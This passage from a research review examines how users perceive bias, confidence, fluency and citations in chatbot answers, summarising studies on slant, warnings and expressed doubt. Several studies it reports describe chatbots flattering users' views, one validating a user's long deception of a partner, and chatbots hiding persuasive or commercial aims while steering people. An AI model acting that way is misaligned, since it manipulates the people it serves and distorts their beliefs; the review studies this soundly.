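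The reply about values is strong, because no fact could make "abolish the death penalty" correct. The agreement between the parties is weaker evidence. Democrats know which party talks more about climate change, so a Democrat might label an accurate sentence about warming as left-leaning without thinking it unfair. The agreement shows that readers can tell which side an answer helps. It doesn't show whether the answer helps that side more than the evidence warrants. Hall accepts that people may see a correct answer as slanted or a wrong one as neutral. He planned to test questions with clear factual answers, and thought that people might find even a just-the-facts tone biased.

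When the researchers instructed the models to take a neutral stance, the answers contained more words such as "complex" and "balance", and readers, especially Republicans, saw less slant in them. Readers also rated the neutral answers higher in quality and trusted them more, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models again. In the later run, Democrats and Republicans rated unslanted answers much higher in quality than answers that leaned toward either side, including their own, and so did independents.

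It is unclear how much of this improvement came from the arguments in the answers and how much from their tone. A phrase like "careful consideration" can make any answer sound fair. In an experiment in *Can AI Debias the News?* (2026), language models replaced some of the words in left-leaning news articles with less slanted ones but left the arguments unchanged. The substitutions made no significant difference to how biased or trustworthy conservative readers found the articles. If chatbot answers work the same way, a company that wants its model's answers to seem less biased would have to change which arguments the model gives, not only the wording.

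Language models playing the part of readers did respond to the new wording. This fits Hall's finding that models often judge political bias differently from real Americans, and it is a reason not to treat automated graders' scores as a measure of what users perceive.

### The hostile media effect

People on opposite sides of a dispute often see the same news report as biased against them, which is called the hostile media effect. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) demonstrated it with American television coverage of the 1982 massacre of civilians in the Sabra and Chatilla refugee camps in Lebanon. Much of the coverage concerned how far Israel was responsible. In the study, 144 Stanford students watched 36 minutes of this news and rated its treatment of Israel from 1 (strongly biased against Israel) to 9 (strongly biased in its favour), with 5 meaning fair. The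 average rating was 2.9 among the 68 pro-Israeli students, 6.7 among the 27 pro-Arab students, and 3.8 among the 49 with neutral or mixed views.

Vallone and colleagues found two reasons for this gap. The groups disagreed about what fair coverage would look like, because a person who thinks the evidence overwhelmingly supports one side will find a balanced report too kind to the other. They also disagreed about what the programmes contained. The pro-Israeli students estimated that 57% of the references to Israel were unfavourable and 16% favourable, while the pro-Arab students estimated that 26% were unfavourable and 42% favourable. After the researchers adjusted for these estimates, the groups still differed over how biased the coverage was, so both reasons seem to matter.

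Among partisans on both sides, students who said they knew more about the conflict saw more bias against their own side, perhaps because they could think of more facts that the programmes had left out. Similarly, the users best able to notice that a chatbot has omitted an argument may also be the most inclined to see hostility in a fair answer.

The effect does not always appear when partisans read the news. Vallone and colleagues had also surveyed 160 voters just before the 1980 presidential election, and two-thirds of them thought the media had been fair. Of those who disagreed, 89% thought the coverage had hurt their candidate. After the election, the researchers showed specific articles to supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of them felt strongly about either man, so the effect probably depends on how much people care.

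Partisan hostility can't explain most of what Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed on the direction of the slant and differed over its size. If hostility were the main cause of the ratings, Democrats would have seen a right-wing slant in the answers that Republicans considered left-wing. Hostility may still help explain why Republicans saw a larger slant.

### Agreement that looks like neutrality

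Unlike a television report, which is the same for every viewer, a chatbot can agree with each of its users. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on the effects of such agreement, with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models. The researchers first asked participants about their views, such as how far they supported gun control and how certain they were. They then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that validated these views, one that challenged them or one with no special instructions, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*.

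Participants considered the agreeable chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are better than average* reports that the samples contained similar numbers of Democrats and Republicans. A chatbot that validates a supporter of gun control leans the opposite way from one that validates an opponent, yet each can seem neutral to its user.

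The agreeable chatbots also made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. They did this by presenting facts one-sidedly, while their validation mainly made the conversations more enjoyable. The slant that changed users' opinions was largely in which facts the chatbots selected, and users failed to notice it.

The disagreeable chatbots changed opinions too. After talking to them, people held less extreme views and were less certain, even though they considered these chatbots highly biased. Noticing the bias may have weakened its influence but didn't remove it.

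Rathje and colleagues also found that people preferred agreeable chatbots to disagreeable ones. This does not necessarily contradict Hall's finding that readers of every political group favour unslanted answers, because the two studies offered different choices. Hall's readers could compare a slanted answer with an unslanted one, while Rathje's participants chose between chatbots that agreed with them and chatbots that argued back. Hall's readers were also judging answers to general questions, while Rathje's participants had told the researchers their own views and then discussed them.

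People may miss the same kind of slant in personal advice. Schneier on Security's *AI Chatbots and Trust* (2026) describes a separate study in which participants found flattering and balanced answers equally neutral. One user had pretended to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed. The model replied that this seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". The almost clinical wording sounds impartial, but the reply sides completely with the user and leaves out the girlfriend's perspective.

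When the user has no prior view for the chatbot to flatter, how openly it takes a side matters a lot. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (2026), researchers built one left-wing and one right-wing fact-checking chatbot. Most participants correctly perceived which way theirs leaned, even though both chatbots judged at least 80% of headlines correctly.

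They did much worse when a chatbot had a commercial aim. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), a chatbot steered people towards sponsored products, and only 22.3% of participants reported any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, the share fell to 14.6%. Most of the people who failed to identify the sponsored products had not noticed any steering. Political slant may be easier to recognise, because people know what left-wing and right-wing arguments sound like. But on an unfamiliar political question, users, much like these participants, have no clear idea of what a balanced answer would include.

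### Accurate history and changed opinions

In many experiments on political persuasion, researchers tell the chatbot to persuade. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an accurate account written without such an instruction could also change opinions. In the study, 1,912 Americans read short summaries of the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and of a series of student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up departments of ethnic studies.

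Each participant read one of four versions of the summaries. One version came from Wikipedia, and OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the others. For the default version, the researchers told the model only to act as a historian and teacher. For the other two, they gave it opinions to adopt, liberal for one and conservative for the other. All the summaries were factually accurate but differed in framing.

Participants then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate and whether schools should use the curriculum to advance social justice. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

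| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal | 3.67 | +0.21 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative | 3.36 | −0.11 | −0.13 |

The last column gives the difference in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's opinions vary. An effect of 0.14 is small. A randomly chosen reader of the default summaries would have a more liberal opinion than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time, compared with 50% if the summaries made no difference. Still, the default summaries had about half the effect of the deliberately liberal ones, although nobody had asked for a slant.

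The liberal version made liberals, moderates and conservatives each about 0.2 points more liberal. The conservative version had a significant effect only on conservatives. Readers may have resisted arguments from the other side, but this doesn't explain why conservatives accepted the liberal version. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own lean and produced less persuasive text.

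The evidence that the default version changes opinions is weaker than the overall average suggests, because this version had no significant effect within any of the three ideological groups. Small samples could explain this. An effect of 0.14 is only just detectable with nearly 480 readers per version, and the researchers would usually miss it after dividing those readers by ideology. However, their additional statistical tests gave moderate support for no effect in any of the groups, and if that were true, it would be hard to see how the default version could have changed opinions in the sample as a whole. The default slant probably has a small effect, but a larger experiment could still show that it is close to zero.

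In *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs* (Dolan, 2026), Daniel Karell, one of the researchers, says the team would probably have found nothing if it had used famous events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001, because people already have firm views about them. The results therefore apply best to subjects readers know little about, which are also the ones they are likely to look up. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o tended to frame a range of similar events in a liberal way, but they measured the effect on readers for only two. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may frame history differently.

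Wikipedia is also an uncertain baseline. Rozado (2024) used a language model to classify the sentiment in Wikipedia passages that mention political figures, and found that it tended to be somewhat more negative for right-of-centre figures. The Signpost (2024), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, noted that a conservative think tank, the Manhattan Institute, had published the analysis without peer review, but considered it worth taking fairly seriously. If Wikipedia leans left, GPT-4o's summaries lean further left than the comparison suggests, but if it leans right on these two events, the summaries might be closer to neutral. The experiment shows that one account made readers more liberal than the other did, but not which one was balanced.

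Readers may well have missed the slant, as the title of Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) implies, but the published article reports no measure of whether they noticed it. Some may have recognised the liberal framing and found it convincing. Karell told Yale that the effects are modest but could build up in people who often use chatbots to look up facts. This is plausible, but testing it would require a longer study, because the experiment measured opinions only once, immediately after the reading.

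Conversations can have a similar effect. Aldahoul and colleagues randomly assigned voters to discuss political issues with a chatbot to get information. These voters became up to 5 percentage points more likely to express the chatbot's preference. People who followed the news closely, cared about politics or knew language models well were no less susceptible.

### Whether noticing a slant protects against it

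Noticing a slant seems to give users some protection, but how much depends on what they know about it. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to talk with a version of GPT-3.5 that had liberal, conservative or neutral instructions. They didn't tell participants that it might be biased, so participants had to notice any slant for themselves.

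In one task, participants played mayors dividing money among public safety, education, veterans and welfare. They showed their budget to the chatbot, discussed it and then made a final decision. Democrats who had talked with the conservative chatbot cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' share by 5.5. Republicans who had talked with the liberal one cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0.

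The liberal and conservative chatbots used much the same persuasion techniques, including appeals to values and to authority, but they framed the issues differently. The conservative one emphasised citizens' safety and the sacrifices of veterans, while the liberal one emphasised a fairer society and the needs of vulnerable residents. A mayor could accept all these considerations as relevant and still set a different budget depending on which chatbot they had used.

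About 54% of the people who used a slanted chatbot said that it was biased, close to the 50% expected from random guessing between yes and no. Those who noticed the bias did not move significantly more or less towards the chatbot's position than those who didn't. The same was true in another task, in which people learned about obscure topics such as covenant marriage (a form of marriage that is harder to end).

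These results are only weak evidence that noticing bias doesn't protect users from it. Only about 50 people in each party noticed the bias, so the study could easily have missed a moderate protective effect. People also weren't randomly assigned to notice it. For example, those who argued most with the chatbot may have been both more likely to notice its bias and more interested in what it said. Fisher and colleagues found hints that people who knew more about AI were less affected, but those comparisons weren't randomized either, and the pattern appeared in only some of the tests.

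An experiment can avoid this problem by warning some users at random. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who each held an economic belief that most academic economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT, which was instructed not to make up evidence, then tried to change their minds in a three-round conversation.

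Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no warning. Another quarter read that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The other half read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Half of these participants also read about the political connections of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and saw a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

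Among people who saw no warning, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by an average of 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (margin of error 16% to 40%). The version without Altman reduced it by 23%. The general warning made no measurable difference. A user who knows only that an answer may be biased doesn't know which way to correct for it, so the standard notice that a chatbot can make mistakes may not help either.

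Knowing the direction of the chatbot's slant made people more sceptical, but the chatbot was giving them the view that most economists hold. The strongest warning therefore harmed accuracy by reducing the share of people who completely abandoned their mistaken belief from 34.4% to 22.1%.

The warned users also probably weren't correcting for a slant in the chatbot's answers. Republicans read a warning that the training data leaned left and Democrats read one that it leaned right, and both groups became harder to persuade, although everyone was talking to the same model. The participants also couldn't tell how large the supposed slant was, or whether it affected the question they were discussing. In the transcripts, people who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued more, so they were defending their existing belief against the chatbot rather than simply ignoring it.

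The warnings were themselves biased by selection. Republicans read that Altman had donated $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. DiGiuseppe and Robison used only true statements, but showing each group different ones made both more likely to think that ChatGPT favoured the other side.

A warning is better justified when the chatbot really has a hidden aim. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults discuss a policy with a chatbot that argued for it and hid its aim of persuading them. The model was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, much newer than those in the other experiments. One group saw no notice, another saw a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated, and the third saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including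 the position it would argue for and the order to hide its purpose.

Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice, by 13.1 points with the label, and by only 6.3 points when people could read the instructions. The label failed because at least 98% of each group, including the one without a label, already realised that they were talking to an AI chatbot. Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Act has required chatbot providers to make sure that users know this. The rule may have other benefits, but on this evidence it does little to protect people from persuasion.

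The instructions were more useful because they told people which way the chatbot would push and how. People who had read them argued back more and found the conversation more manipulative, but about half of the effect remained. Some of that remaining effect may have been reasonable, since an argument can be good even if the person or program making it has an agenda. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also caution that the disclosure might become less effective as people get used to seeing it.

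A similar notice would be hard to write for the kind of slant that Shu and colleagues studied. When a chatbot summarises the Seattle strike, there may be no secret instruction for a company to reveal. The company could publish the model's average lean, but this would mislead users on topics where the model leans the other way, and they might apply it to balanced answers. A more useful notice would name the argument or fact that an answer has left out, so users could judge its importance. None of these experiments tested such a notice.

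## How fluent and confident answers raise trust

People usually ask a chatbot about things they don't know, so they can seldom judge an answer by its content alone. In *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, Everett, Claessens and colleagues state as a general principle that people infer their trust in AI. A chatbot user has to infer it mostly from how easily the answer reads, how quickly it appears, how long it is, whether it cites sources and how sure it sounds. Researchers can vary each of these cues without changing the answer's substance.

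### Why easy reading passes for truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which someone takes in information. People tend to treat this ease as a clue to other things, including whether a statement is true. In 1999, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. Participants judged the easy-to-read statements true more often than chance would predict, but not the hard-to-read ones.

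Repetition has a similar effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino reported in 1977 that students who rated plausible statements on three occasions, two weeks apart, came to believe the repeated ones more, whether they were true or false. The usual explanation for this "illusory truth effect" is that people process a familiar sentence more easily and mistake the ease for a sign of truth. In a 2015 study led by Lisa Fazio, the effect appeared even when people knew the correct fact.

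These experiments used isolated pieces of trivia, so applying their results to chatbots is an extrapolation, but a plausible one, because chatbots write clear prose and often repeat points. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a closer test with AI writing tools, in which people saw the same texts appear on screen at different speeds. They rated quality highest when the text appeared slightly faster than average reading speed, which was also the pace they found most comfortable. But the effect was small, and a reader can think a text is well written without believing it.

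In 2008 the communication researcher S. Shyam Sundar proposed that people assume a machine's selections are objective and free of ideological bias, a rule of thumb he called the machine heuristic. He was writing about things like automatically selected news rather than conversational chatbots.

It is unclear whether people apply this rule to chatbots. The Americans in Hall's study knew they were judging AI models and still saw a slant in most of them, so they didn't assume that a machine must be neutral. But Hall's team had asked them to look for slant and given them two answers to compare, unlike someone who reads a single answer at home. The people who considered agreeable chatbots unbiased may have been applying the rule, or they may simply have liked hearing their own views.

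### Machines that seem sure of themselves

Colombatto and Fleming (2026), in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, tested whether people think machines are more confident in their decisions than humans are. In the first of seven experiments, 113 participants watched an agent choose which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern. After each choice, they rated how confident the agent seemed, from 0 to 100. The researchers described one agent as another person and the other as a robot, but used the same formulas to generate both agents' choices, mistakes and response times. On average, participants rated the robot's confidence at 54 and the person's at 46.

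Participants also thought an agent was more confident when it chose quickly. This was true of both agents, but speed mattered about a quarter more for the robot. A machine that always chooses quickly therefore seems more confident both because it is a machine and because it is fast.

The gap remained in several variations of the experiment. When the researchers removed the pictures of the agents and called the machine a "computer algorithm", it scored 57 to the person's 48. In a quiz about which of two countries had the larger population, the scores were 63 and 59. When participants made their own choices and then received advice, they changed their minds more often if the advice came from an algorithm than if it came from a person. But when the agents named the emotion on a face, the machine had no overall advantage in confidence or trustworthiness.

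Colombatto and Fleming suspected that people were relying on beliefs about what machines are good at. To test this, they showed participants one algorithm that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54% of the time. They then made the two equally accurate and asked participants to rate how confident each seemed. The algorithm with the better record was rated 59 and the other 55. Past accuracy therefore affects how confident a machine seems, although this gap was smaller than the one between robot and person in the same kind of task.

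None of these agents was a chatbot or gave a written explanation. The experiments also measured apparent confidence, which is different from the neutrality Sundar meant. The result for emotions does suggest a possible limit to the machine's advantage. If people credit machines with skill at facts but not at human judgements, they may accept a chatbot's figures and be warier of its opinions, which would be roughly appropriate. But they may also accept a one-sided selection of facts, because it looks like any other list of facts.

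### Answers that appear at once

A chatbot's speed affects people differently. The French Ministry of Culture runs a website called compar:IA, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Its designers expected faster answers to seem more fluent or reliable. Chen and colleagues could check this because, from March 2026, the site sometimes reused old answers. If a model had already answered the same opening question, the site randomly showed visitors either a new answer as the model wrote it or a stored one that appeared in a fraction of a second.

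The instant answers did much worse. Chen and colleagues found 265 texts that had been shown both instantly and as they were being written. Leaving out ties, these texts won 29% of their votes when they appeared instantly and 57% when visitors watched them being written. Visitors also gave reasons that sounded like judgements of substance, calling the same words less complete, more superficial and more often incorrect when they appeared instantly.

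Seeing the text being written, rather than the wait itself, apparently helped an answer win. Among answers that appeared gradually, those that took unusually long for their length won no more often than the others, and a slow first exchange made visitors slightly less likely to ask a second question. Visitors may have taken the gradual writing as evidence of effort, or found it easier to follow than text that appeared all at once, but we can't tell from the data which is right. A vote between two answers also measures preference, and someone may prefer an answer without being willing to accept it unchecked.

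In a laboratory experiment, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction and Perception*, gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before it began each answer. Those who waited 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than those who waited longer. Many participants interpreted the delay as deliberation, though some became frustrated or wondered whether the system was reliable.

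These results are compatible with Colombatto and Fleming's if people interpret speed according to the task. Someone who picks the larger of two countries without hesitating probably knows the answer, while someone who hands over an essay instantly probably hasn't thought about it. So people don't always trust a chatbot's written answers more when they arrive faster.

### Longer explanations

Length has a more consistent effect. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compared how confident a model was in its answer with how confident readers became after seeing its explanation. The model's confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer, which researchers can extract but users normally don't see.

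In all, 301 people each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o had answered trivia questions. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge of the exam subjects, so they had little besides the text to judge by.

Steyvers and colleagues measured two gaps between readers and models. One, the calibration gap, is the difference in how closely their confidence matches accuracy on average. The researchers grouped answers by how confident readers were in them and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. If readers were 90% confident in a group of answers and 60% were right, the error for that group would be 30 percentage points. Averaged over all the groups, with larger groups counting for more, the readers'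 error was much greater than the models'. On the exam questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right.

The discrimination gap concerns how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is measured by how often a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, which would be 50% of the time by guessing. The right answer scored higher 75% to 78% of the time using the models' own confidence, but only 59% to 60% of the time using the confidence of people who read the models' ordinary explanations. The models' internal probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but most of it did not reach readers.

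In a second set of experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanations. For GPT-3.5, the long versions had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". Readers were least confident in answers with no explanation and most confident in those with long ones. But the extra text didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. They scored 54% with long explanations and 57% with none, which is not a meaningful difference.

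How much people overestimated the models depends partly on the questions. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, so the models got only 50% to 63% right. Someone used to a chatbot that is usually right would naturally guess too high. The choice of questions can't explain the discrimination gap, because the models' confidence scores were tested on the same questions. The models are very old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes, but a low error rate doesn't help a reader find the errors that remain.

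Longer answers also have more room for mistakes, so outside the laboratory, readers who find length reassuring may be more confident in answers that are more likely to contain an error.

### Citations that few people check

A citation should be a better reason for trust than length, since the reader can follow it. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, had 303 people ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers cut the answers to three sentences and attached zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to pages that a Google search had found for the answer, while others saw citations taken at random from earlier participants' questions, so an answer about the moon might cite a page about cooking.

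Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. Most of the increase came from having any citation at all, and the difference between one and five could easily be due to chance.

Ding and colleagues also conclude that even random citations raised trust, but their evidence for this is thin. After adjusting for participants' characteristics, they estimate that a citation raised trust by 0.39 points and that making it random lowered trust by 0.27. This leaves a random citation only about 0.13 points better than none, which is probably too little to distinguish from no effect in an experiment of this size. The analysis also treats each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes all the results look more certain than they are.

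Participants checked the citations for only 193 of 1,976 answers, or about 10%, even though hovering the mouse over a citation number to see the web address counted as checking. More than half of the participants shown five citations did this at least once, compared with a quarter of those shown one.

Trust was lower for the answers that people checked. Ding and colleagues favour the explanation that people check answers they already doubt, though checking could also reduce trust. The experiment can't show which is right, because participants chose when to check. If seeing a bad source damaged trust, people who had uncovered a random citation should have trusted the next few answers less, but there was no sign that they did.

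People also rated answers to political questions about 0.3 points higher than other answers. Ding and colleagues suggest that participants worded these questions to fit what they already believed and got agreeable answers. The experiment didn't measure whether this happened, but it would fit the finding that models tend to accept a question's premises.

People's own reports of how often they follow sources are unreliable. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave participants answers from an AI search engine with links attached. Participants said they based their own answers on the linked sources 64% to 72% of the time, but they clicked on a link only 31% to 35% of the time. One said they assumed the AI's answer was right if a link's title matched it. This habit would not have protected them from the disguised partisan sites that NewsGuard found in election answers.

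### How a chatbot words its doubts

If confident answers raise trust, answers that sound unsure should lower it, as is well established for human advisers. *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) cites research in which people were more likely to ask for advice when the adviser seemed confident, but notes that the role of confidence with generative AI remained unclear.

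People respond strongly to how a model phrases an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on answers with different opening phrases. The figure was 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 16% for "While there is some uncertainty, I would guess", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". It was 68% for a plain "I would answer it's", so people relied on an answer more often than not when the answer gave no indication of confidence. The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, so small differences between phrases mean little.

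Kim and colleagues tested expressions of doubt in a more realistic setting. In September 2023, they gave 404 Americans eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional search engine, which the researchers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, and could also search the web. The answers were right for four questions and wrong for four. The first group saw answers that expressed no doubt. For the second, half the answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and for the third, half began with a phrase such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The fourth group saw no AI answers.

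| What participants saw | Agreed with the AI's answer | Answered correctly | Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers without doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.25 |
| Half with "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% | 2.91 |
| Half with "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.36 |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% | – |

The fourth group did not see the AI's answer, so its agreement rate shows how often people reached the same answer on their own. People who read "I'm not sure" agreed with the AI significantly less, and were right significantly more often, than people who saw its answer without any expression of doubt. For people who read "It's not clear", the differences were in the same direction but smaller, and could be due to chance.

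Kim and colleagues placed the doubts at random, so they gave no information about which answers were wrong. The doubts seem to have worked by making people more careful. Participants relied less on the AI's answer when it came with a doubt, and those who read "I'm not sure" searched the web more often on those questions. With either wording, doubt helped more on questions the AI got wrong than it hurt on questions it got right. That result depends on the AI being wrong half the time. If it had been right 95% of the time, the same random doubts would mostly have made people less likely to accept correct answers.

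Kim and colleagues conclude that doubt works better in the first person ("I'm not sure") than in impersonal wording ("It's not clear"). The evidence for this is weaker than the table suggests, since the two wordings did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. When the researchers compared doubtful and plain answers within each group, "It's not clear" had the larger effect, reducing agreement from 84.7% to 70.9%. "I'm not sure" reduced it from 79.5% to 73.4%, which was not a significant change.

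A possible explanation for both comparisons is that "I'm not sure" is about the speaker, so it may make readers more cautious about everything the system writes, including answers without doubt, while "It's not clear" is about the question and gives them less reason to be cautious about other answers. Participants' accounts partly support this. About 21% of those who read "I'm not sure" attributed the doubt to limitations of the AI, compared with 7% of those who read "It's not clear". The second group more often blamed conflicting information or a hard question. Those who read "I'm not sure" were also the only group that became less willing to use the system, which gives companies a commercial reason to avoid the wording that may make users most careful.

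Steyvers and colleagues looked at what happens when the doubt is accurate rather than random. They had the models write explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers' confidence rose with each step. The researchers then kept only the cases in which the wording matched the model's confidence. There, the calibration gap shrank considerably, and readers became better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

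This was a simulation based on selected responses, so nobody used a chatbot that consistently matched its wording to its confidence. People who used one might learn to rely on the phrases more, which would strengthen the effect. The matched wording also did not help people answer the exam questions themselves. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but usually had no better one.

Accurate confidence is more useful to people who can check a doubtful answer. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve logic puzzles with an AI that displayed a confidence score. Scores that matched the AI's real accuracy improved people's decisions by about 20%. Unlike a specialist exam question, a logic puzzle contains everything needed to check the solution. However, the scores were numbers, which are more precise than the phrases chatbots use to express confidence.

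### Whether readable answers teach better

Clear writing can help people learn, so fluency is not only a source of error. In *Generating the Past*, Karell, Shu and colleagues (2025) tested how many facts people could recall after reading about a historical event. In the first of two experiments, 193 Americans read either a ChatGPT summary of the Seattle General Strike or a blog post about it by experts at the University of Washington. The ChatGPT readers answered more questions correctly, with an effect size (*d*) of 0.48. This means that a randomly chosen ChatGPT reader would score higher than a randomly chosen blog reader about 63% of the time.

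This comparison favoured ChatGPT because the researchers had given it the quiz questions and told it to include the answers. The second experiment, which compared ChatGPT summaries with Wikipedia articles about the strike and the student protests of 1968, was fairer because it used only questions that every text could answer. The effect was again 0.48. Knowing that an AI had written the text made no significant difference, and people with different levels of education and income all benefited.

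Karell and colleagues think readability may be the reason. The ChatGPT summaries had shorter sentences than the Wikipedia texts and scored as easier to read on two standard formulas. But the researchers can't be certain from so few texts, and they cut the Wikipedia articles to the same length as the summaries, which may have made the articles choppier.

People also learned more facts from the ChatGPT summaries with a deliberate liberal or conservative slant than from Wikipedia. This second experiment had the same events, versions and number of participants as the one in which Shu and colleagues measured changes in political opinion, so it appears to be the same study with a different outcome measured. If so, the liberal summaries that taught people more than Wikipedia did also made them more liberal.

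Other research has found that chatbots make learning shallower. Researchers from Wharton and New Mexico State University ran seven experiments with more than 10,000 participants, according to Digital Watch's *Study finds AI summaries can flatten understanding compared with reading sources*. Participants learned about topics such as gardening and health from either a chatbot's summary or a web search, then wrote advice for others. Chatbot users learned faster but wrote shorter advice with fewer concrete facts. In PsyPost's *Learning via ChatGPT leads to shallower knowledge than using Google search*, one of the researchers says the difference remained even when both groups saw identical facts. Readers who didn't know how the writers had learned found the chatbot users' advice less helpful and were less likely to follow it.

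The two sets of experiments measured different kinds of learning. Karell and colleagues gave everyone a finished text of similar length and asked about specific facts immediately afterwards, which favours a text that states those facts clearly. In the other experiments, the people who searched had to read several sources and combine the information themselves. A chatbot's summary saves people this work, but doing it may help them use their knowledge later. Neither set of results shows that people who learn from a readable summary become better at judging whether it is true.

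### When fluency is a fair sign of quality

Fluency is often a reasonable clue that a human writer is right. People who understand a subject usually find it easier to write about it clearly, while those who are guessing tend to be vague or hesitate. The clue works as long as good writing is more common among right answers than among wrong ones.

Suppose residents of the invented town answer questions on a local forum, and 60 out of every 100 answers are right. Of the right answers, 80% are well written, but only 40% of the wrong ones are. That makes 48 well-written right answers and 16 well-written wrong ones, so a well-written answer has a 75% chance of being right. Now suppose a chatbot is also right 60% of the time, but 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones are well written. A well-written answer from the chatbot is no more likely to be right than any of its other answers,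 so its chance is still 60%. A resident who trusts the chatbot's well-written answers as much as the forum's will overestimate their chance of being right by 15 percentage points.

Real chatbots are a little more informative than this, since the readers in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments did slightly better than guessing. But the confidence a model expresses can also mislead. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence* reports that the stated confidence of three models, including GPT-4o, followed the difficulty of the questions less closely than people's confidence does. Their stated confidence also changed when they answered in the role of an expert or a layman, although their accuracy stayed the same. A human adviser usually needs some expertise to sound like an expert, but a model can sound like one just because it was instructed to.

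Training can make a confident delivery an even weaker clue to accuracy. The experiments on length and delivery show that people judge answers on more than their substance, so post-training on those judgements can make answers longer or more confident without making them more accurate. It probably rewards a friendly tone too.

A developer could make confident wording a fair sign of accuracy again by tying it to the model's internal probabilities, as Steyvers and colleagues' simulation suggests. This would help with factual errors much more than with slant, because the model's confidence applies to the answer it gave and not to arguments it left out. For example, a chatbot's high confidence that crime in the invented town fell this year can be justified even if its answer omits the longer rise.

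## How personalised and warm answers change trust

A chatbot can fit an answer to the person who asks. "Personalisation" can mean several ways of doing this, some of which affect only how an answer sounds, while others affect which facts the user reads. Suppose a resident of the invented town owns a bakery and thinks the mayor has failed, and a chatbot has stored both details from earlier conversations. She asks it whether the town is getting safer.

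| What the chatbot does | Example | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Uses her details to make the answer relevant | "Burglaries of shops on your street fell this year." | Which facts she reads |
| Argues in terms chosen for her | "You wouldn't judge your bakery by one good week, so look at all five years." | Wording and emphasis |
| Adopts a warm tone | "What a thoughtful question! I'm so glad you asked." | Wording |
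| Agrees with her | "You're right, the mayor has failed. Crime rose again this year." | Which facts she reads, and whether they are true |

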